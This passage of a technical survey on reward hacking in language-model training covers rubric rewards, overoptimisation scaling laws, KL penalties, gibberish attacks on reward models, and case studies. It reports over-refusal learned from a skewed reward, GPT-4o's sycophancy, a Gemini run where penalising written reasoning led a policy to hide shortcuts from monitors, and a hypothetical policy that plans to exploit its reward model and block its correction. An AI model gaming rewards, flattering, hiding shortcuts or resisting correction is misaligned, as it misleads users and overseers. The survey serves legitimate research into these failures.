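*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still sums the criteria but varies which ones are included. At each training step it removes a random share of them, always keeping at least three, and scores every response to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded only some of the time. Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, however. If half the criteria are removed at random, the chance that three versions of the same requirement are all removed is only about one in eight. Block Dropout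 therefore removes similar criteria together, which raises that chance to one in two.

Late in training, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 57.4 in science when dropout removed half the criteria and 50.4 without dropout, according to a stronger judge than the one used for the reward. In medicine, it scored 30.1 with dropout and 28.2 without. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A slower decline is to be expected, because Yang, Guo and colleagues show that dropout changes only the scale of the average advantage. Good content can still offset bad at the same rate as before, but less predictably. In the painkiller example, the dose criterion is missing from half the updates, and the dangerous answer gets full marks in those updates.

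Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, make credit diminish as the total score grows. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares a response's score with that of a reference response and trains on

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry probability of beating the reference, so it never exceeds 1. It rises by 0.23 when a response goes from level with the reference to one point ahead, but by only 0.01 when it goes from four points ahead to five, so a policy gains almost nothing by raising an already high score.

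Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO. After one pass through the data, PAR's length-controlled win rate against the starting model was 70.8%, while the policy trained on the raw score had collapsed to 0.1%. Their best checkpoints were about equal, at 69.4% and 70.5%. PAR therefore gives developers more time to stop training, but it doesn't produce a better policy if they stop at the right moment. With GRPO, training on the raw score caused no reward hacking in their experiments, and PAR helped only slightly.

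PAR transforms the total score, so it can't change which of two answers to a prompt scores higher. If an answer with a dangerous dose scored higher before the transformation, it still does afterward. To keep extras from offsetting an error, diminishing credit has to apply to the extras rather than to the total, and their combined credit has to be capped below the weight of the critical criterion.

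### When refusing becomes the safe choice

Making errors very costly has a risk of its own, because a policy can avoid most errors by not answering. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, built a reward with this fault on purpose. Their policies received an image and a request, and were supposed to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The reward depended on the label of the request:

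| Request | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The rewards all have the correct sign for the risky and harmless requests. But if the policy believes a request is risky with probability $q$, refusing earns $3q - 1.5(1-q)$ on average and answering earns the negative of that, so refusing is better whenever $q$ exceeds one third. The reward also included a penalty of 0.01 per word and a bonus of 0.1 for responses of more than five words, which together lower the threshold to about 23% when the choice is between a six-word refusal and a 100-word answer.

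In the main training set, 36% of the requests were risky and the rest harmless. A policy that ignored both the image and the request would therefore average +0.12 by refusing everything and −0.12 by answering everything, even before the length penalty. Until a policy learns to tell risky requests from harmless ones, it does better by refusing.

A much larger model then judged the trained policies' responses, counting needless refusals and stock phrases as reward hacking. The reward hacking rate was 42.6% for a policy with 2 billion parameters and 18.3% for one with 32 billion. When Yao and colleagues added ambiguous requests, for which refusing always earned a higher reward, the smaller policy's rate rose to 48.1%. Even the largest policy gave a worse response than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons.

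To correct this, a second reward slightly penalized refusing an ambiguous request and credited substance with up to 3 points for words shared with a reference answer. These points were proportional to the square root of the share of the reference covered. Covering the first quarter therefore earns as much as covering the rest, so even a modest attempt scores well. The rate of reward hacking fell to 25.5% for the smallest policy and 11.9% for the largest. A heavy penalty can be right when an error is dangerous, but a good answer must then earn enough reward to make the attempt worthwhile.

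### Criteria, judge or sum

Researchers disagree about which part of a rubric reward is mainly at fault for reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues blame the judge for part of it and the criteria for what remains even with a good judge. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also blame the criteria. In their example, a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name.

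Their remedy is to find and fix a rubric's flaws before training starts. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, another confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. The revised rubrics picked the better of two responses in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The method can find only defects that the confirming model recognises. It also looks only for responses with full marks, so it can't find a response that fails the critical criterion but makes up the points on other criteria.

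*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* replies that the medical criteria are not the problem, since changing only how they combine improves the policy. The clearest evidence is the version that groups the original criteria without rewording them. The single overall score did better, but it lets the judge mark down a rambling answer for reasons not on the checklist, so it may change the criteria as well as how they combine. ProRubric explicitly changes both, since a failure clause is a new criterion.

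The study's data also show how much the criteria matter. Adding the one criterion for appropriateness raised the weighted sum's result from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. The study reasonably doesn't count this improvement as part of its method, because the new criterion measures almost the same thing as the physicians' test, but the original rubrics still left out something physicians care about. The added criterion also had a large weight, between a fifth and a half of the combined weight of all the others.

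Adding that criterion to ProRubric recovered 17 of the 28 points, more than either change alone, so in medicine both the criteria and the way they are summed appear to contribute to the loss. In science, the criteria more often require an actual derivation. Grouping those criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so the wording seems to matter more there.

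Both repairs can fail if the judge is unreliable. Requiring several criteria to hold together works only if the judge detects when one fails, and the most common error Mahmoud and colleagues found was crediting a response that met only part of a requirement. Adding criteria can increase reward hacking if the check is crude. When Yao and colleagues added credit for mentioning objects in the image, and checked it by matching words, reward hacking rose by 2 to 3 points at every model size. When a large model checked whether claims fitted the image, a similar addition reduced reward hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the reliability of the check decides the outcome, but the second test also used a different task, questions about charts.

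A developer can check for each fault before training by taking a good answer, removing its key advice and adding some padding. If a careful person disagrees with the judge about which criteria the edited answer meets, the judge needs replacing. If the judge's verdicts are right but no criterion covers the missing advice, the rubric needs another criterion. If a criterion registers the loss but the edited answer still scores higher than the original, the fault is in the weights or in summing the criterion scores.

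## How a reward fails as optimisation proceeds

Developers can measure, repair and reweight a reward only on collected responses, but training then produces different ones. The reach condition requires the reward to credit those correctly too, which is hard to check because they do not exist yet when the developer runs the tests.

### How training leaves the collected responses behind

Suppose a legal assistant's answers cite up to three cases, and the answers with more citations were usually better in the collected comparisons. The reward model learns to add half a point per citation, which is a good rule for those answers.

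In the first rounds of training, answers with three citations score highest in their groups and become common, and quality improves. But a policy that usually writes three citations will sometimes write four or five. The starting model almost never did that, so the original comparisons include no such answers. The reward model gives the fifth citation the same half point as the second. Answers with five citations become common, then answers with seven, and by then the policy has run out of relevant cases and is citing irrelevant or invented ones. The reward model has not changed, and it is as accurate as ever on the original comparisons.

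*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward favoured surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The model added more of these features until its responses reached the length limit. Because the researchers designed the proxy to reward these features, the run shows how far a policy will exploit a flawed reward, but gives little evidence of how often learned reward models have such flaws.

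### Why the highest score carries the largest error

A response's score is its true quality plus an error, $r = r^* + e$. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so choosing the highest score selects for both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed. If a response scores $s$ above average, its expected lead in true quality is

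$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}\; s.$$

When quality and error have equal variances, error makes up half of the amount by which the selected response's score exceeds the average. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of four responses scores about 1.5 above average, of which 0.7 is error, and the highest-scoring of 100 scores about 3.5 above average, of which 1.8 is error. Selecting from more candidates therefore still improves quality, but only by half as much as it raises the score.

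For true quality to fall, the errors have to be concentrated among the highest scores. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five possible answers:

| Answer | How often the starting model writes it | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

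The reward model is nearly right about the three common answers and badly overrates the two rare ones. Among pairs of different answers from the starting model, it ranks 94% correctly. Best-of-$n$ selection then gives these averages:

| Candidates | Score | True reward | Share of answers that are d or e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 15% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 28% |
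| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 48% |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 100% |

With a few candidates, selection mostly replaces the worthless answer a with the good answer c. As the number of candidates grows, the sample nearly always includes d or e, which score higher than c. The score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect that quality peaks at eight candidates.

The errors can also be common. In a second version of the example, the reward model gives the common, worthless answer a score of 0.90, the highest of any answer. Choosing the higher-scoring of just two candidates then lowers the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.18.

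One remedy is to make selection less sensitive to differences in score. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) adds random noise to each score before picking the highest, originally to protect the privacy of the people whose comparisons trained the reward model. As the number of candidates grows, this approaches the optimal policy for the KL-penalised training objective. If the errors are normal with standard deviation $\sigma_e$ and the noise has scale $\tau$, the average error of the chosen response levels off at $\sigma_e^2/\tau$, whereas under ordinary best-of-$n$ it grows without limit. Doubling $\tau$ halves that limit but also makes selection less responsive to real differences in quality.

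### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the rise and fall systematically. Asking people to judge responses throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, and optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. They then scored the results with the gold model.

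They measured the policy's distance from the starting model as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. The gain in gold score followed one curve for best-of-$n$ and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

In both curves, $\alpha$ sets the initial benefit and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the first curve peaks at a gain of 1 when $d = 2$, which takes about 150 candidates. At 60,000 candidates the gain has dropped to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

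Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance. A larger policy improved less with training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the starting model than best-of-$n$ did for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods optimise. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance and only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

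The gold model is also a reward model and probably shares errors with the proxies. If both score flattery too highly, the gold score rises as the policy becomes more flattering. Gao and colleagues therefore regard their measurements as a lower bound on overoptimisation. The measurements also exclude the gap between what people choose and what they want.

The original experiments did not yield a clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a given prompt makes a share $p$ of all responses suitable. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no method can gain more than

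$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The limit on $M$ exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average. If every response suits every prompt, going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 therefore raises the ceiling by only 16%. The useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the data, and a policy that exceeds it risks exploiting errors.

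Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation, which is surprisingly good because the underlying model assumes that a comparison between two responses gives no information about similar responses. The result supports the early square-root rise that Gao and colleagues found, though both studies used a reward model in place of people.

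The curve does not always have this shape. True reward never rose in the legal-reasoning run, and Wahi cites Khalaf and colleagues, who also describe steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. A reward can also fail without any change to the policy's weights. In Wahi's earlier work, an automatic search revised a prompt until the share of explanations that a judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

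### When staying close to the starting model helps

If a reward's errors lie far from the collected responses, a policy that stays close to those responses should avoid most of the errors. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a version of this. It defines reward hacking as a fall in true reward below the starting policy's level, and applies the term only when the proxy has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. The correlation matters because nobody would speak of reward hacking if the objective had nothing to do with the goal, as Laidlaw points out in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (2025).

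Their theorem measures distance by the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1,$$

which is the coverage $C$ of Huang and colleagues minus one. If $\Delta J_r$ and $\Delta J_{r^*}$ are the policy's gains in proxy and true reward, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{r^*}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the starting policy, then

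$$\frac{\Delta J_{r^*}}{\sigma_{r^*}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta J_r}{\sigma_r} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the new policy keeps only the top-scoring share of the starting model's responses. The guaranteed gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is:

| Share kept | $\chi^2$ | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
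| Top half | 1 | +0.40 | +0.12 |
| Top tenth | 9 | +0.50 | −0.55 |
| Top hundredth | 99 | −1.86 | −6.34 |

A negative number means the theorem no longer rules out a loss. With a correlation of 0.9, keeping the top tenth is certain to help, but keeping the top hundredth may not. These are worst cases. If the true reward were also normal and the relation between the two rewards held even at the highest scores, keeping the top hundredth would gain 2.4 standard deviations.

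The theorem suggests subtracting $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the reward, with $\lambda = \sigma_r\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so the penalty is stronger when the correlation is weaker. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework. The chi-squared penalty is much harsher than the KL penalty on responses that the starting model rarely writes. In the earlier example, the starting model writes an overrated response once in 10,000 samples, and a KL penalty of weight 0.1 let its share grow to 69%. Under the chi-squared penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$, making that response more common raises the penalty ten times as much as it raises the reward, so the best policy leaves it at one in 10,000. But the penalty would hold back a rare and truly excellent response just as much.

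Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties using a large reward model as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and a policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16. Training with the KL penalty gave 16.81 and with the chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. They used the true reward to choose the best weight for each penalty, which a developer could not do. The experiment is good evidence that some penalty helps, but weak evidence that chi-squared works better than KL in RLHF.

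The case for penalising differences in the situations a policy reaches, rather than in its individual actions, is stronger for agents that act over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the starting policy at each step, so a penalty on its actions stays small while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in the situations reached worked much better in that simulation, where penalising actions failed to improve on the starting policy.

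Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show when a KL penalty can fail completely. It depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. Suppose a policy increases the probability of errors above $t$ to $1/t$. This raises its average score by about 1 or more, because those errors are all larger than $t$. The table gives the KL divergence this takes:

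| Size of error | Heavy tail, probability $t^{-3}$ | Light tail, probability $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Above 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score with almost no KL divergence by very occasionally producing a response whose score is far too high. Its other responses stay the same, so the true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that the score can grow without limit this way while the KL divergence approaches zero. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit, provided that the true reward is itself light-tailed and has no upper bound.

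The scores of two public reward models, measured mostly on random token sequences and text from a chat model, appeared to be light-tailed, though one result was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found none that raised the score enough to justify the KL penalty. Using the best string 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

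Even if errors are light-tailed, the gold score can fall when errors depend on quality, which Kwa and colleagues think explains the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. In their example, true quality is normal with standard deviation 1, and the reward model makes errors, with standard deviation 2, only on responses within 1 of the average. The errors are zero on average at every level of quality. Yet nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre responses with large errors, because responses good enough to earn those scores without an error are even rarer. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore brings average quality back to where it started.

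Wahi's distance bound needs no assumption about tails or independence, only that the errors on all responses lie within a range of width $M$. The policy's average error can then differ from the starting model's by at most

$$M\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}.$$

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much probability can move between two distributions with a given KL divergence. In the five-answer example, $M$ is 1. For best-of-8, the bound on the growth in average error is 0.78, and the actual growth is 0.10. At a KL divergence of 2, the bound reaches 1, which is the whole range, so it no longer limits the growth.

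Even a tight bound would limit only how much the error grows. In the version where the reward model overrates the most common answer, best-of-2 stays within a KL divergence of 0.2 from the starting model and still loses over 40% of the true reward. Limiting this divergence helps when the reward model accurately scores what the starting model usually writes.

### High scores for meaningless text

The search by Kwa and colleagues was a weak one, as they acknowledged. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning instead. They trained an attacking model with GRPO and passed its output through a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary, so that the reward model received text without meaning. The main target was a Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. On 100 prompts its average scores were:

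| Response | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | 17.5 | |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Scrambled output, before training | −18.2 | 1% |
| Scrambled output, after training | 43.8 | 100% |

The winning strings mixed fragments of several languages with repeated programming terms. A second kind of scrambling and a second reward model gave similar results.

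This reward model does not generally give high scores to text far from its training data. It correctly gives random text low scores, so a developer who tested it on random text would have concluded that it was safe. But there are so many possible strings that some get absurdly high scores, and an optimiser guided only by the score can find them.

Ordinary training is less likely to find such strings. The scrambling turned fluent text into gibberish from the start, and Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty. In the search by Kwa and colleagues, the best string had a KL divergence of about 10 units per token. At that rate, a penalty with a weight of 0.1 would subtract about 2,000 points from the score of a 2,048-token string, the length used in the attack, but the string leads GPT-5's answer by only 26 points. With a weight of 0.0001, which *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*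 (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used in other experiments, the penalty would subtract about 2 points. The estimate is rough, and the penalty is probably smaller for repetitive strings because each repetition makes the next one more predictable.

### A policy that can plan

In all these experiments the optimiser found the reward's errors by trial and error, so the developers could watch the early attempts. A policy that can predict the consequences of its actions and aims for a high score could instead plan how to exploit the reward model and do so on its first attempt. In an extreme case, an agent with access to the reward model's weights could use them to search for situations with very high scores and then bring one about.

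This could happen even if the labels were perfect and the policy's only goal were a high score from the reward model. Fresh labels would come too late if the first occurrence were already a disaster. The policy might also foresee that the developers would correct the reward model, and try to prevent the correction because it would count as a loss by the current scores.

Several replies are possible, but none settles the matter. More capable reward models may be more robust, but they would have to be robust in every situation the policy could bring about, including ones unlike any in the training data. It might be enough for the highest-scoring situations to be fairly good, but whether they are depends on how wrong the reward model is at its extremes. Developers could penalise the policy for searching for weaknesses in the reward model, if they could tell such a search from ordinary problem-solving.

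Penalising the policy when a detector flags an unfamiliar situation seems more promising, because recognising that something is strange is easier than judging its value. But training would then reward the policy for fooling the detector, and the penalty would also discourage good things that are new. Keeping the policy close to approved behaviour has a similar drawback, since an agent that may only do what people have already approved is not very useful. A more drastic option is to train directly on the expensive human judgements, without a reward model.

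The argument applies to policies that represent their reward and plan to raise it. A policy can pad or flatter without doing either. The argument is a reason for caution about capable agents, but it does not explain the overoptimisation curves.

### Fresh comparisons

For policies that do learn by trial and error, the most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's own responses. In the legal example, people would compare answers with five citations against answers with three, and the retrained reward model would stop crediting the extra ones. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the total gain is

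$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k.$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. It grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the second round adds more than twice as much as the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of reward model and policy training, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people and a small policy of 410 million parameters. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, though for most methods the gains diminished after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every method they tried. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was reliable but limited how far it could improve. Policies that carried over earlier training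 often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

Fresh labels correct only errors that the labellers notice. This experiment used simulated labellers that were right by definition, so it cannot show what happens when people miss the same false claim in every round.

People can also collect new comparisons where the reward is likely to be wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a hand-written reward and has people compare the behaviour of the policy trained on it with that of a trusted reference policy. The method learns a correction that leaves the reward unchanged where it already agrees with people. Where it disagrees, the correction tends to lower the reward for the worse behaviour instead of raising it for the better one, because most harmful errors are overestimates. The experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models,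 and the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

### Ensembles and reward models that search for their own errors

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can disagree about unfamiliar responses, so an ensemble scores each response with several models and takes the average or the lowest score. If one of three models overrates an answer by 3 points and the other two are right, the average overrates it by 1 point and the lowest score is correct. However, taking the lowest score penalises a good answer if even one model underrates it.

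The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. If each model's error has standard deviation $\sigma_e$ and any two errors have a correlation of $c$, the average of $k$ models has an error of

$$\sigma_e\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{k}}.$$

If reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three models reduces the error by 18%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 29%. Models that learned from the same raters will share the raters' preference for flattery. Training then favours these shared errors, which the ensemble still rewards. Wolf and colleagues note that earlier work found only limited improvements from averaging, and Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of their study that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Wahi makes the same point about panels of judges, which may agree because they like the same familiar phrases.

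A developer can also look for a reward model's errors before the policy exploits them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, which uses the reward model to guide this search. A language model trained to write good answers proposes several likely next words, and REFORM picks one that lowers the score while keeping the text fluent. Repeating this produces good answers that the reward model underrates. To produce bad answers, REFORM uses a second language model, trained on reversed preferences, and picks words that raise the score. REFORM adds any answer that reverses the original ranking to the training data with the correct label, then trains a new reward model on all the data.

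They did this for only the 5% of pairs with the lowest loss, which added about 10% to the data. They tested the new reward models on answers with padding, repetition, misspellings or capital letters. On average, the new models' accuracy fell less than that of an ordinary reward model or of RRM, which adds many more pairs. The new models did slightly worse on capital letters. Their accuracy on unaltered answers dropped from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Policies trained with the new models were at least as harmless as before and about as readable.

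The labels are a weak point because the method assumes that a model trained to write good answers still writes them while the search steers it towards low scores. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people check the examples, and they say that the search cannot find every error. It considers only words to which a language model assigns high probability, so it would never produce the strings that Zhang and colleagues found. Those strings would be little help, though, against a policy that adds a fourth citation.

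## What a policy learns from misdirected credit

Users never interact with the reward model, so its errors in assigning credit affect them only through habits the trained policy has learned. OpenAI and Google have together described three cases in enough detail to trace such a habit back to the reward. In each case, the reward credited or penalised a sign of some content rather than the content itself.

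### A reward for playfulness

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes its models' habit of comparing things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The company first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not look alarming at the time.

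The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time the company could see where it was concentrated. Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, came with an instruction to use language playfully and not to treat serious subjects too solemnly. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output.

The instruction explained some of this. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

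Comparing outputs for the same task removes the undetermined amount $f(x)$, but it does not isolate the effect of the word "goblin". An answer that contains the word is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to credit playfulness. Deleting the word and scoring the answer again, as in the earlier methods for measuring credit, would show how much the word contributed to the score. The policy learns to use the word even if the word itself didn't raise the score, because the update makes the whole answer more likely.

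The reward also may not have been wrong about any single answer. OpenAI remarks that one "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The problem is repetition across many answers, which a reward that scores one answer at a time can't measure. Suppose a creature metaphor slightly improves an answer for readers who have not seen one recently. A reward that correctly credits it in each answer will train the policy to use it every time, and readers will tire of it. The four conditions don't cover this problem because they apply to one response at a time.

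OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt called for the Nerdy personality. Yet during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. If the rate under Nerdy had gone from 1 answer in 100 to 5 in 100, for example, a rate of 1 in 10,000 elsewhere would have gone to about 5 in 10,000. The policy uses one network for every prompt, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. A developer who checked the reward only on ordinary prompts would have checked it only where training never used it. The parallel rise is good evidence of transfer, but the direct test would be a second training run without the reward, and OpenAI does not report one.

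The habit also spread through reused data, because developers often fine-tune models on model-written outputs. In the loop that OpenAI describes, some rewarded answers contain the tic, the policy then produces it more often, and those outputs become fine-tuning examples. The habit can then persist without a reward. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

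OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the habit. The habit is still in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for users who want the model to mention the creatures.

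### Approval as a sign of quality

The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users, involved thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, a much more plausible measure of quality. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret because people also click it for answers that agree with them. The updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

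*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to the company's fuller account, the update combined several changes, including the feedback signal, better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

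Simple arithmetic shows how harmless changes can add up to this. Say that flattery started with a credit of −0.25 and that each of three changes raised it by 0.1. Any one change leaves the credit at −0.15 and any two leave it at −0.05, so the policy still learns not to flatter. With all three the credit is +0.05, and training begins to reinforce what it used to suppress. (Memory and data are not reward signals, so for them the sum is only an analogy.)

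A new signal can also weaken an old one without contradicting it. Under GRPO, if a new signal doubles the spread of scores in a group, each score difference due to the old signal counts half as much.

The tests before launch missed the problem partly because they relied on user approval, which training had just raised, so they could be expected to go well. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. None of the offline evaluations used to decide on the launch tracked sycophancy. The company gave users' reactions more weight than its expert testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

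### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to learn how the model reached its result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the policy took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

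According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those mentioned at all fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the fall in hacking-related terms would then come from the policy writing less about each shortcut. Someone who relied on the reasoning to find shortcuts would miss about four times as many as before.

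A small GRPO group shows why the misplaced penalty has this effect. An honest attempt earns half marks, 0.5, and a shortcut that fools the check earns 1. The penalty is 0.6. The table gives the advantages when there is no penalty, when the penalty falls on mentioning the shortcut, and when it falls on taking it:

| Attempt | No penalty | Penalty for mentioning | Penalty for taking |
|---|---|---|---|
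| Honest, half marks | −1.41 | −0.51 | +1.41 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | +0.71 | −0.89 | −0.71 |
| Shortcut, unmentioned | +0.71 | +1.40 | −0.71 |

Penalising the policy for admitting a shortcut makes the push towards the silent shortcut twice as strong as it would be with no penalty, and the honest attempt still becomes rarer. The direction condition fails for the admission because admitting a shortcut lowers the score, even though it reduces the harm by letting a reader discount the result.

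Google's evidence that the penalty caused the change is a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the scoring process. In that run, the policy mentioned hacks about as often at the end of training as at the start. The run with the penalty was small, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs, and it did not contribute to any production model. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

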